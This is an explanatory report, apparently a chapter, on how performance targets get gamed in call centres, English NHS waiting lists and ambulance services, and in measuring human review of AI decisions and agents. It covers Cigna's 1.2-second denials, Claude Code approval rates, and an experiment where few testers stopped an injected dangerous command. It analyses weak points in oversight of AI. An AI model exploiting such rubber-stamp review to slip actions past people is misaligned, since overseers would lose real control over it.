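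### How review desks differ

Teams that review AI decisions work under the same conditions that make empty responses possible in a call centre. Cases arrive in a queue, a computer times them, and checking quality takes a lot of work. The TIGTA auditors, for example, listened to 200 of nearly 3.8 million recorded calls.

A review desk's response times, like its coverage, depend on what it counts. If a reviewer passes a difficult file to a specialist who looks at it a week later, the desk could record two quick reviews and leave out the week between them. The IRS similarly counts each transferred call as a separate service when it calculates average waits.

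But callers know when an agent has hung up on them. They can complain or ring again, which gives the call centre more work and leaves a trace in its records. A claimant usually has no contact with the reviewer and can't tell whether anyone read the file. She may suspect a mistake if the agency refuses her claim, but if it pays her too much, she may never notice, and has little reason to complain if she does. An unread approval therefore saves time for the desk and may never create more work.

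Call centres can also record calls so that someone else can check them. A review of an AI decision may leave only a time and a click, which don't show whether the reviewer considered the evidence.

Empty reviews are also harder to spot from their results than empty calls. An agent who hangs up solves almost nothing, but a reviewer who approves everything unread will usually leave a correct decision in place. In the benefits example, 9,500 of the AI's 10,000 decisions would still be correct if the reviewers never opened a file, so most claimants would have no error to complain about.

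## Reclassified cases and adjusted waiting times in hospitals

Unlike call centres, hospitals often know what happened to the people they served, so researchers can compare waiting times with deaths, lost eyesight and patients' own accounts of how long they waited. Much of the evidence comes from England, where in the early 2000s the government imposed unusually heavy penalties for missing waiting-time targets.

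From 2001, the government gave each hospital organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) a yearly rating of zero to three stars. It later rated ambulance services and other NHS bodies, about 600 in all. Bevan and Hood explain that each rating summed up results on about 50 kinds of targets, and that a few "key targets" mattered most. Waiting times dominated the hospital ratings.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how a bad rating could end a career. In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with zero stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

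The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments then fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. But much of the data came from the organisations the government was rating, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood had to piece together their evidence of gaming from inspections, spot checks and anecdotes. They can show that gaming happened, but not exactly how common it was.

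### Changing the category, clock or status

Reclassification means changing a case's category, clock or status so that it no longer counts against a target. It isn't always gaming. For example, when a hospital takes a dead patient off its waiting list, it changes the case's status and makes the list more accurate.

Ambulance services could meet their main target by reclassifying calls. They had to reach 75% of Category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Each service decided which calls belonged in Category A, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. A service that reaches 70 of 100 Category A calls in time misses the target. If staff then move seven of the late calls to a less urgent category, the service has reached 70 of 93, or 75%, and meets the target even though no ambulance arrived sooner.

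Staff at many services alleged that this was happening, but the Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate at the time, found hard evidence of it only once. Honest disagreement about a vague definition could also explain much of the variation in Category A shares. The allegations looked more credible in 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service contacted the NHS counter-fraud service. An audit then found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that in some cases staff had changed a call's urgency after the job to fit the time the ambulance had taken.

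Staff who altered the recorded times left clearer evidence. When nobody alters the times, the number of responses declines unevenly from minute to minute, with no particular jump at eight minutes. At some services, the inspectors found a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just after it. They used the number of responses between seven and eight minutes to predict how many there should be between eight and nine, and compared that prediction with the recorded number. They analysed all the English services and found that staff had "corrected" times at about a third of them.

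The shape of the data can also be misleading. One service had a spike at every minute because staff rounded many of the recorded times to the nearest minute, which was poor record-keeping but not gaming.

The inspectors estimated that the corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20%. So most of the improvement may have been real, even at the worst offenders, though the estimate doesn't cover changes of category or disagreements about when the clock should start. Public exposure didn't end the practice. Auditors found that control-room staff at the Wiltshire service had changed the times of nearly 600 Category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

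Hospitals could also delay the start of the measured wait without falsifying anything. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target for A&E. A waiting ambulance can't answer another emergency call, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which a patient died. Part of the improvement in the hospital's figure came from holding up ambulances, which made it harder for the ambulance service to meet its own target.

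Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed. Some hospitals met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds, which changed the patient's status but left the patient on a trolley.

Some responses to the target are harder to judge. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra A&E staff while the government was measuring performance. Patients who came in that week did get faster care, so in one sense the hospitals met the target honestly. But if the extra staff left the following week, the result was a poor guide to the rest of the year. Hospitals also cancelled planned operations during the measured period, which left other patients worse off.

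### What patients and outside checks revealed

In 2004-05, hospitals reported that 96% of A&E patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember, or may count from the ambulance's arrival instead of from registration. The gap of 19 percentage points is a good reason to check the hospitals' records, although it doesn't show which figure is right.

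Checks on the waiting lists for planned care found both mistakes and manipulation. Auditors who visited 41 organisations in 2002 found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. An earlier investigation found that nine organisations had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff had made some of the changes by following incorrect procedures, while other changes looked deliberate. In five of the nine organisations, the adjustments became known only after pressure from outsiders.

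Accurate waiting times can also hide serious harm. In an extreme case of output distortion, one major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. The waiting times for new patients may all have been correct. The hospital learned of the damage because staff filled in clinical incident forms for all patients.

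A similar scandal broke in the United States in 2014, in the hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had a target of seeing new patients within 14 days, and waiting times affected managers' bonuses. The hospital system in Phoenix reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary-care appointment, but the department's inspector general found that a sample of 226 veterans had waited 115 days on average. About 1,700 more veterans were waiting for an appointment but weren't on the official electronic list, so their waits weren't counted. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned that May.

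### Cases that disappear from the waiting list

In England, the current dispute is about cases that leave the waiting list for planned care without a recorded reason. The list counts "pathways", each running from a referral to the start of treatment led by a senior specialist. Someone waiting for both a knee operation and a skin clinic is on two pathways. The NHS aims for 92% of pathways on the list to have lasted no more than 18 weeks, but it hasn't met this target since 2016, according to *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025), an analysis for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank.

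Each month, hospitals report how many pathways started and how many they completed. The difference should match the change in the size of the list, but it doesn't. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* defines the discrepancy as follows:

unreported removals = list at start + clock starts − completed pathways − list at end

For December 2025, NHS England (2026) reported 1,643,445 clock starts and 1,426,850 completed pathways, so the list should have grown by 216,595. Suppose it stood at exactly 7.3 million both at the start and at the end of the month. The calculation is then:

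7,300,000 + 1,643,445 − 1,426,850 − 7,300,000 = 216,595

Unreported removals would be 13% of all pathways that left the list that month. If the list had instead shrunk by 50,000, there would have been 266,595 unreported removals, or 16% of the pathways that left.

This figure is what remains after accounting for the other numbers, so it also includes their errors. If a hospital reports a clock start by mistake, the formula counts an unreported removal even though nobody left the list. Late paperwork also creates unreported removals. If a hospital discovers in June that it treated someone in April, it will take the patient off the list but can't include the treatment in June's completed pathways. It can correct the April figure later, but may never do so. Unreported removals also include duplicates and people who missed their first appointment.

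Watson and Fisher raise the more worrying possibility that some referrals are removed without being reported. When the NHS's electronic referral system can't offer a patient an appointment, it puts the referral on a separate list, and removes it automatically if nobody acts on it for 180 days. Hospitals should include these referrals in their waiting-list figures but don't always do so, so it is unclear how many are removed without being reported and how many never appear in the figures at all.

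Neither an unreported removal nor a completed pathway shows whether the patient was treated. Hospitals can complete a pathway because a specialist decides against treatment, or the patient declines it or dies. NHS England has a recorded reason for about 113,000 of the unreported removals in 2025. In 49% of these, the patient had started treatment, compared with 50% of completed pathways. The similarity is reassuring, but 113,000 is a small fraction of the total, and hospitals that recorded a reason may differ from those that didn't.

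Many more patients leave the list without treatment than are counted as unreported removals. Removals for reasons other than treatment averaged about 654,000 a month between July 2024 and September 2025, according to a written answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Hospitals*. Many of these removals will have been proper, for example when a specialist decided that surgery would do more harm than good.

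### Paying hospitals to check their lists

Validation means checking whether the entries on a waiting list are accurate and whether each patient still needs to be on it. It only partly overlaps with unreported removals, because if staff discover in time that a pathway ended this month, they can report it as completed.

The NHS paid for extra validation in 2025-26. Hospitals and other providers received £33 for each clock stop above an agreed baseline, a total of £32.535 million over the year, according to ministers' answers to MPs collected by Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman. At £33 each, this would pay for about 986,000 clock stops. The government says it doesn't hold a central figure for how many pathways validation removed.

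This payment rewards removing patients from the list rather than checking whether they still need treatment. Suppose a clerk phones ten patients and finds that two no longer need treatment and eight still do. All ten calls make the list more reliable, but the hospital can earn at most £66, all of it from the two removals. It would earn more if the clerk also removed a patient who hadn't answered the phone.

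As safeguards, the government says a clinician must agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the doctor who referred them, and both the patient and the family doctor should get a letter. But ministers gave MPs no figures for how often hospitals follow these rules, how many patients they wrongly remove from the list, or how many they later put back. The payments give hospitals a reason to remove people who still need care, but there is no good evidence of how often this happens.

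### The target that NHS England met in March 2026

NHS England's interim target for 2025-26 was to have 65% of the waiting list waiting no more than 18 weeks. It met the target in March 2026, the last month of the financial year. However, HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* reports that experts attributed the "majority of the improvement" that month to a "record" rise in unreported removals.

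The median wait on the list fell from 13.2 weeks at the end of February (NHS England, 2026) to 11.3 weeks at the end of March (NHS England, March notice, 2026), then rose to 11.9 weeks by the end of June (NHS England, June notice, 2026). These figures don't show how much of the change came from treating people.

Removing patients can raise the percentage even if nobody gets treatment. In December 2025, 61.5% of pathways were within 18 weeks. On a list of 1,000, this would be 615 short waits and 385 long ones. If a hospital removes 54 of the long waits, 615 of the remaining 946 are within 18 weeks, and the hospital reaches 65%. If those 54 patients had already had their operations, 61.5% was too low and 65% is correct. If they still need operations, the hospital has reclassified them and is hiding the delay. The percentage is the same in both cases. (Removing short waits would lower it, so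 the effect depends on who leaves.)

NHS England has a substantial defence, because unreported removals have fallen in both share and number. They have averaged 14% of all removals since 2021, compared with 17% before the pandemic. The monthly number fell from about 281,000 before the pandemic to about 265,000 in 2025-26, based on the annual total of 3.18 million that the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) gave in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament. In 2025-26 hospitals also completed a record 18.6 million pathways, 2.8% more than the year before.

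NHS England also matched unreported removals to records of hospital care. In 2025, at least 73% involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of completed pathways. Both figures are minimums because the analysis leaves out scans and can't link every appointment to a pathway. But "some care" could be a single specialist consultation, after which the patient still needs an operation. Annual or multi-year averages also can't show what happened in March.

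The critics are mostly making a different point, about why the list shrank. Watson and Fisher calculate that in May 2025, hospitals completed 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals. The list would have grown without unreported removals, but it fell by 29,814. Unreported removals had averaged about 245,000 a month over the previous two financial years, so a rise of just 12% could account for a fall of that size. Unreported removals can therefore be a fairly steady share of all removals and still determine whether the list grows or shrinks.

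A Sky News analysis, republished by Vibe 107.6 as *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, compares the current government with the previous one. If unreported removals had stayed at their earlier level, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000. The difference of 220,000 is two-thirds of the fall, not the one fifth in the headline. The headline figure may come from counting only removals with no recorded care. If these were 27% of the 220,000, they would come to about 59,000, or 18% of the fall.

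The statistics regulator partly agreed with both sides. In March, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) concluded that the waiting-list statistics still met its code of practice. Later that year, it told Andrew that the statistics don't clearly separate patients who were treated from those whom hospitals removed without treatment, or show whether a removed patient later rejoins the list. Suppose a hospital wrongly removes a woman after 40 weeks, and her doctor refers her again. If the hospital counts her wait from the new referral, ten weeks later she will be recorded as having waited ten weeks, although she has been waiting for almost a year.

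NHS England has begun to publish the number of unreported removals alongside its other figures. It also planned a nine-week effort to improve the data in summer and autumn 2026, and a detailed analysis of why the removals happen. It doesn't appear to have published that analysis by early December. Unreported removals probably made the list shrink faster, but nobody can yet say how many of those patients still needed treatment.

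### England compared with its neighbours

Despite the gaming, England's targets seem to have shortened waits considerably. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have public health services, but their governments didn't publish star ratings or threaten managers in the same way. All four countries adopted the target of reaching 75% of the most urgent ambulance calls within eight minutes.

| Country | Patients waiting over 12 months for planned admission, March 2003 | Urgent ambulance calls reached within eight minutes |
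|---|---|---|
| England | Almost none | Met the 75% target on average from 2003 |
| Scotland | 10% | Under 60% |
| Wales | 16% | Under 60% |
| Northern Ireland | 22% | 51% (2005-06) |

In 2000-01, before the ratings covered ambulances, three of England's 32 services met the eight-minute target. By 2004-05, 26 of 31 did. Wales missed the target and responded by lowering it to 65% and then to 60%.

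Changes within England also suggest that the ratings mattered. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and in each of those years only one service reached 75% of them within eight minutes. A general improvement in ambulances or staffing should have speeded up responses to these calls too. A slower standard for these calls counted for little in the ratings, and the number of services meeting it fell from 18 in 2001-02 to 11 in 2003-04. Some of the faster responses to urgent calls may therefore have meant slower responses for other patients.

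Bevan and Hamblin think the English system worked because it threatened reputations. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers publicised some hospitals' safety results, sent others their results privately, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals with public results made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers didn't expect to lose patients, and later analysis showed that they hadn't, but poor performers worried about their reputations.

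The comparison between countries can't show exactly how much the ratings achieved. England also increased health spending, although differences in total funding don't explain why it did better than its neighbours. Scotland and Northern Ireland set later deadlines for the ambulance target, so their services had less reason to hurry. Different definitions of an urgent call could also have distorted the results, but auditors found that Wales would have had only 0.6% more Category A calls under England's system, far too few to explain the gap.

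It also compares reported speed, not lives saved. The government justified the ambulance target by estimating that it could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year. A Scottish study of people whose hearts had stopped found that 6% survived to leave hospital, and estimated that 8% would have done so if crews had reached them in eight minutes, and 10% in five. These estimates assume that ambulances really do arrive earlier, so they don't apply when an arrival after eight and a half minutes is merely recorded as eight.

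### Did the four-hour target save lives?

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimates that the four-hour target in A&E shortened affected patients' time there by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. This is the strongest evidence that a crude speed target can do a lot of good even when people distort their decisions to meet it.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye couldn't compare hospitals with and without the target, because it applied everywhere in England and no systematic data existed from before it began. In their 2019 draft, they instead used bunching, which looks for an unexpectedly large number of cases next to a threshold. They applied it to 24.7 million A&E visits between April 2011 and March 2013.

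A graph of how long patients stayed has a large spike just before four hours. The economists fitted a smooth curve to the patients who left within three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, assuming the target hadn't affected these groups. They then used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between without the target. More patients left just before four hours than the curve predicted, and fewer left afterwards, which implies that hospitals had moved some patients' departures forward. On average, those patients left 59 minutes sooner than they otherwise would have.

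Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving their departures forward should raise the death rate among those who leave just before four hours, even if the target harms no one. Suppose 800 patients would have left in the last hour before the limit anyway, and 20 of them would have died within 30 days. The target adds 200 patients who would have left later, of whom eight would have died. If the target had no effect on health, 28 of these 1,000 patients should die. If only 24 do, the target has prevented four deaths, or 14% of those expected. These numbers are invented, but the fall in the death rate matches the economists' estimate of about 0.4 percentage points.

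Doctors did distort their decisions to meet the target. In the 2018 version of their paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye put the time saved at 19 minutes and estimate that the target raised the share of patients admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions brought no measurable increase in procedures or in time spent in hospital. They seem mostly to have been a way to end the recorded wait, much like reclassifying a trolley as a bed, and they increased total costs by about 5%. Even so, the economists estimate that the target cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasts only one year and that there are no later costs.

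The extra admissions could conceivably have saved lives themselves, so the economists compared the effects across patients and levels of ward crowding. Patients with more serious conditions had larger reductions in waiting and deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. The effect on admissions changed with how crowded the wards were, while the effects on waiting and deaths varied little. Most of the reduction in deaths was among patients with conditions known to benefit from fast treatment. These results suggest that the shorter waits saved lives.

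If hospitals picked healthier patients to move forward, some of the apparent reduction in deaths would come from that choice. The economists checked patients' age, sex and arrival by ambulance, and found only a small difference in the proportion of women. But in the 2018 version, these characteristics explain just 6% of the variation in who dies. A doctor who can see the patient knows much more than that, so the check makes such selection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

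False records are a smaller concern. If staff were inventing times, some final digits should appear too often. A test for this pattern suggested that less than 1% of records were wrong. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid fines that they could have avoided by altering a few more recorded times.

The study estimates what would happen if the four-hour threshold disappeared but hospitals kept the same staff, equipment and computer systems. It doesn't measure the full effect of introducing the target, which also led hospitals to change how they organised A&E. The data measure waiting time from when a patient enters the department or speaks to the receptionist, so the study can't count the harm to someone held in an ambulance outside or to someone at home waiting for that ambulance.

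### When a review desk needs a speed target

The hospital evidence supports speed targets where delay causes the harm, such as when an AI has wrongly stopped someone's benefit payment. An agency has good reason to set a strict time limit for reviewing stopped payments, even if reviewers sometimes respond to it wastefully. It has much less reason to set the same limit for reviewing a complicated award that is already being paid, because a week's delay may cost a little money, while a careless review could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

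Measured waiting time should cover the whole period of harm. For a stopped payment, the clock should start when the money stops and run until the claimant gets a correct decision and any money owed. If it starts only when a reviewer opens the file, the review desk can leave the claimant waiting without the delay being counted, as a hospital can when its clock starts only after a patient leaves the ambulance.

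But faster review won't necessarily be more accurate. Doctors working under the four-hour target ordered about 5% more tests per patient, apparently so that they could decide sooner, whereas a reviewer who saves time by no longer phoning employers gathers less information. Gruber and colleagues could also check the effect of speed against official death records, which the hospitals didn't control. An agency that wants to know whether its time limit helps claimants needs evidence from someone other than the reviewers it is timing about whether the decisions were right.

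## Review times, override rates and relabelled cases in AI oversight

An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers are actually checking the AI's decisions usually starts with its software logs, which show how long each review took, how often reviewers changed the decision, and any reasons they typed in. These records reflect the review more directly than response time does, but careful and careless reviewers can produce the same figures.

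### Time per case

Time per case is the average time between a reviewer opening a file and closing it. Unlike response time, it leaves out the time the file spent waiting.

A short review time may mean that reviewers aren't reading the files, or that the files are easy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that it takes less time to confirm that a photo shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. A reviewer who only has to compare a birth date with the register can do the job properly in ten seconds.

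A long review time may mean that reviewers investigate thoroughly, but it can also include time when the file was open and nobody was reading it. Even reviewers who read carefully may catch few errors if they don't know the subject. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed a developer who had released software written by an AI agent in a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and said the lines "looked legit".

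Time per case is therefore most useful when it is very low. If reading a file takes at least two minutes, a reviewer who closes it in five seconds can't have read it. The agency has to look at individual times to find such cases, because a reviewer who spends five seconds on 90 files and 20 minutes on another ten will average just over two minutes.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known example of very short reviews is the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* (Becker's). At that speed, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds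 to do 50 at a time", The Hospitalist reports.

The doctors used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). ProPublica reported that it let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. A California lawsuit alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a single month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). At one minute per claim, that would have taken 1,000 hours, but even a 31-day month has only 744. If the allegation is true, the director can't have examined each claim.

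Cigna told Becker's that PxDx was a "simple tool to accelerate physician payments" and that the press had grossly mischaracterised it. In court, the company called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

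The 1.2-second figure, which ProPublica took from documents, is strong evidence that doctors didn't consider these claims one by one. It doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. If a health plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule correctly without a doctor. But a denial on medical grounds may depend on facts found only in the patient's file.

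In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let claims against Cigna for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed, given the company's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He found that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged enough facts to support their claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, so he dismissed those claims but let the plaintiffs try again (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025).

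The case hasn't reached trial. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that both sides filed in August with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. They proposed to finish their written arguments in March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

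### Override and agreement rates

In the benefits example, the AI gets 5% of decisions wrong, so perfect reviewers who saw every decision would have an override rate of 5%. A rate of 1% would mean reviewers were missing most of the errors. If the AI got only 1% of decisions wrong, the same rate could mean they were catching every error. An agency that doesn't know how often its AI is wrong can't tell which is happening. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn against confusing a good model with a merely ceremonial review, since either can lead reviewers to approve most outputs unchanged.

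A low override rate can also mean that reviewers aren't free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they were overworked and undertrained. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In those offices, a low rate would have shown only that staff were following the managers' instructions.

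Reviewers can have a high override rate and still be changing the wrong decisions. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that correction. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Even a high override rate among such reviewers wouldn't show that they were removing bias. Two review teams with the same override rate can differ widely in how many errors they correct and how many they introduce.

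If software sends people only the most doubtful decisions, good reviewers should change many of them, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is bad or that reviewers are meddling.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the AI's. If reviewers must either accept or change every decision, the agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so reporting both adds no information. The two rates provide different information if reviewers can pass a case to someone else, or if they make their own decision before they see the AI's.

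Agreement with the AI means more when the reviewer decides first, because it can't have influenced the decision. EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. Every wrong suggestion they followed would count towards an agreement rate.

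Independent decisions can still agree and both be wrong, for example if the AI and the reviewer rely on the same outdated earnings record. A strict count of disagreements also includes trivial differences, such as when the AI awards a claimant $412 a week and the reviewer rounds it to $410.

### Written reasons

Some organisations ask reviewers to write down why they accepted or changed a decision. They may then report the share of files that include a reason, or judge the reasons by their length and detail. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend asking for reasons in the reviewer's own words when the stakes are high.

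Short, repetitive reasons can come from careful review, even if they look careless. A reviewer who writes "birth date matches register" in 200 files may have checked the date each time. A long, fluent reason can come from a reviewer who only paraphrased the AI's explanation or had another AI write one. The AI's explanations can also mislead reviewers who read them. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also cited by the EDPS, wrong treatment recommendations significantly reduced accuracy when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.

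The reasons reviewers record are more useful when someone else can check them. "Income looks plausible" is almost impossible to verify. If the reviewer instead writes that they phoned the employer on 4 March and learned that the claimant earned $1,900, someone can compare the note with the phone log and the payslip. This also makes a false entry riskier to write when it is detailed than when it is vague.

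If approving a decision takes one click but overriding it requires a paragraph of reasons, a reviewer with a time target has an incentive to approve. This is a prediction from the incentives, like the fall in care in the multitask model. The agency could reduce the problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

Some of the best figures on how people review AI come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests and suggests that many do so by reflex. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

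A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because most commands are probably safe. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands and ten are dangerous. A user who stops all ten and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99%. A user who stops only one has a rate of 99.9%. The rates differ by less than one percentage point, although the second user let nine dangerous commands through. People also reject safe commands, perhaps because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the careless user could have the lower approval rate.

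Anthropic has better evidence of carelessness from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automatic check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode missed 11%. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, because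 the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

Rejection rates also depend on what people are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work. They seem to consider plans more carefully, although many of those rejections may reflect taste or a change of mind rather than errors.

More experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. For people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

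Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a company that counted only approvals would conclude that its most experienced staff had stopped supervising. But interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight too. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed.

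Much of the oversight that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues would never appear in an approval log. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that developers often start supervising an agent before it does anything. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and work out a plan with it. They rarely watch the agent as it works, and mostly review the result afterwards.

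They also take shortcuts in that review. Some assume the agent followed the agreed plan, or that its code is right because it passed the tests. Others skim the results, or trust the agent when they don't know the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness. The same people can be strict or relaxed depending on the stakes. One developer reads and approves every line of serious software, and another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

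The interviews show how people supervise agents but not how common each habit is or how many errors it lets through. All 17 interviewees were experienced users, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers.

### How cases leave the review count

All of these figures depend on which AI decisions reach a reviewer, so an organisation can improve them by changing which ones are sent for review. Ambulance services could improve their figures in a similar way by moving late calls into a less urgent category.

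One way is to raise a confidence threshold. Suppose the agency's software estimates the chance that each of the AI's 10,000 decisions is wrong, and sends those with at least a 10% chance to a reviewer. Over 20 working days, it sends 2,000 decisions, of which 420 are wrong. The agency issues the other 80 wrong decisions without review.

The day's 100 files all arrive in the morning. Five reviewers each spend 15 minutes per file, so together they finish 20 files an hour, or 40 within two hours. They correct two-thirds of the errors they see and never change a right decision.

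Now the agency raises the threshold to 20%. Only 40 files arrive each day, and the reviewers finish them all within two hours.

| | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 2,000 | 800 |
| Reviewed within two hours | 40% | 100% |
| Override rate | 14% | 20% |
| Errors among reviewed decisions | 420 | 240 |
| Errors corrected | 280 | 160 |
| Errors remaining | 220 | 340 |

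The desk is now faster and its reviewers seem more vigilant, but 120 more people get a wrong decision. More careful review couldn't make up for this, because even if the reviewers used their free afternoons to catch every error they saw, they would correct only 240, which is 40 fewer than before. The change would be visible if the agency reported coverage as a share of all AI decisions, which falls from 20% to 8%. Coverage stays at 100% if it is measured as a share of the decisions that the software sends for review.

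(If the software instead estimates how likely each decision is to be right, and people review those below the threshold, the agency would get the same effect by lowering it.)

Raising the threshold may still be sensible. It saves 300 hours of review, or two and a half hours for each error the reviewers would have corrected, and the agency might have a better use for that time. Raising the threshold is gaming if the agency does it only to meet the two-hour target and wouldn't want the people who set the target to know about the extra errors.

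A company can also reduce human review without lowering its reported approval rate by moving cases to a lower risk tier. If a company that uses AWS's three tiers reclassifies refunds of up to $500 from high to medium risk, nobody has to approve them any more, but the company can still report that people approve 100% of high-risk actions.

Claude Code users have exempted many commands from review. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can do almost anything. The 97% approval rate covers only the commands that still trigger an approval request.

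This removal of cases is well documented, but it isn't gaming, because the users had no target to meet and probably just wanted fewer interruptions. The claim that organisations raise thresholds or lower risk tiers to improve their review figures is an inference from their incentives and from what happened in hospitals and ambulance services.

An Australian case gives more direct evidence of targets weakening the reviews themselves. From 2016 to 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme automatically compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, influenced by performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Robodebt used simple data matching rather than modern AI, but its reviewers' job was much the same as that of people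 who check AI decisions.

### Renaming a decision as advice

An organisation can also reduce its count of AI decisions by calling some of them advice. If the AI only "recommends" refusing a claim and a clerk clicks to confirm, the organisation can report that a human makes every decision.

The EDPS includes this idea in a list of 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two of the assumptions are that systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected and that they will hand unusual cases to a person. Three others are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and want to do it for the right reasons.

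The other seven are about how people and systems work together:

- Automation doesn't influence people's judgment.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system.
- Reviewers have the authority to disagree.
- People and machines do better together.
- Reviewers have the tools to override the system.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a bad system.

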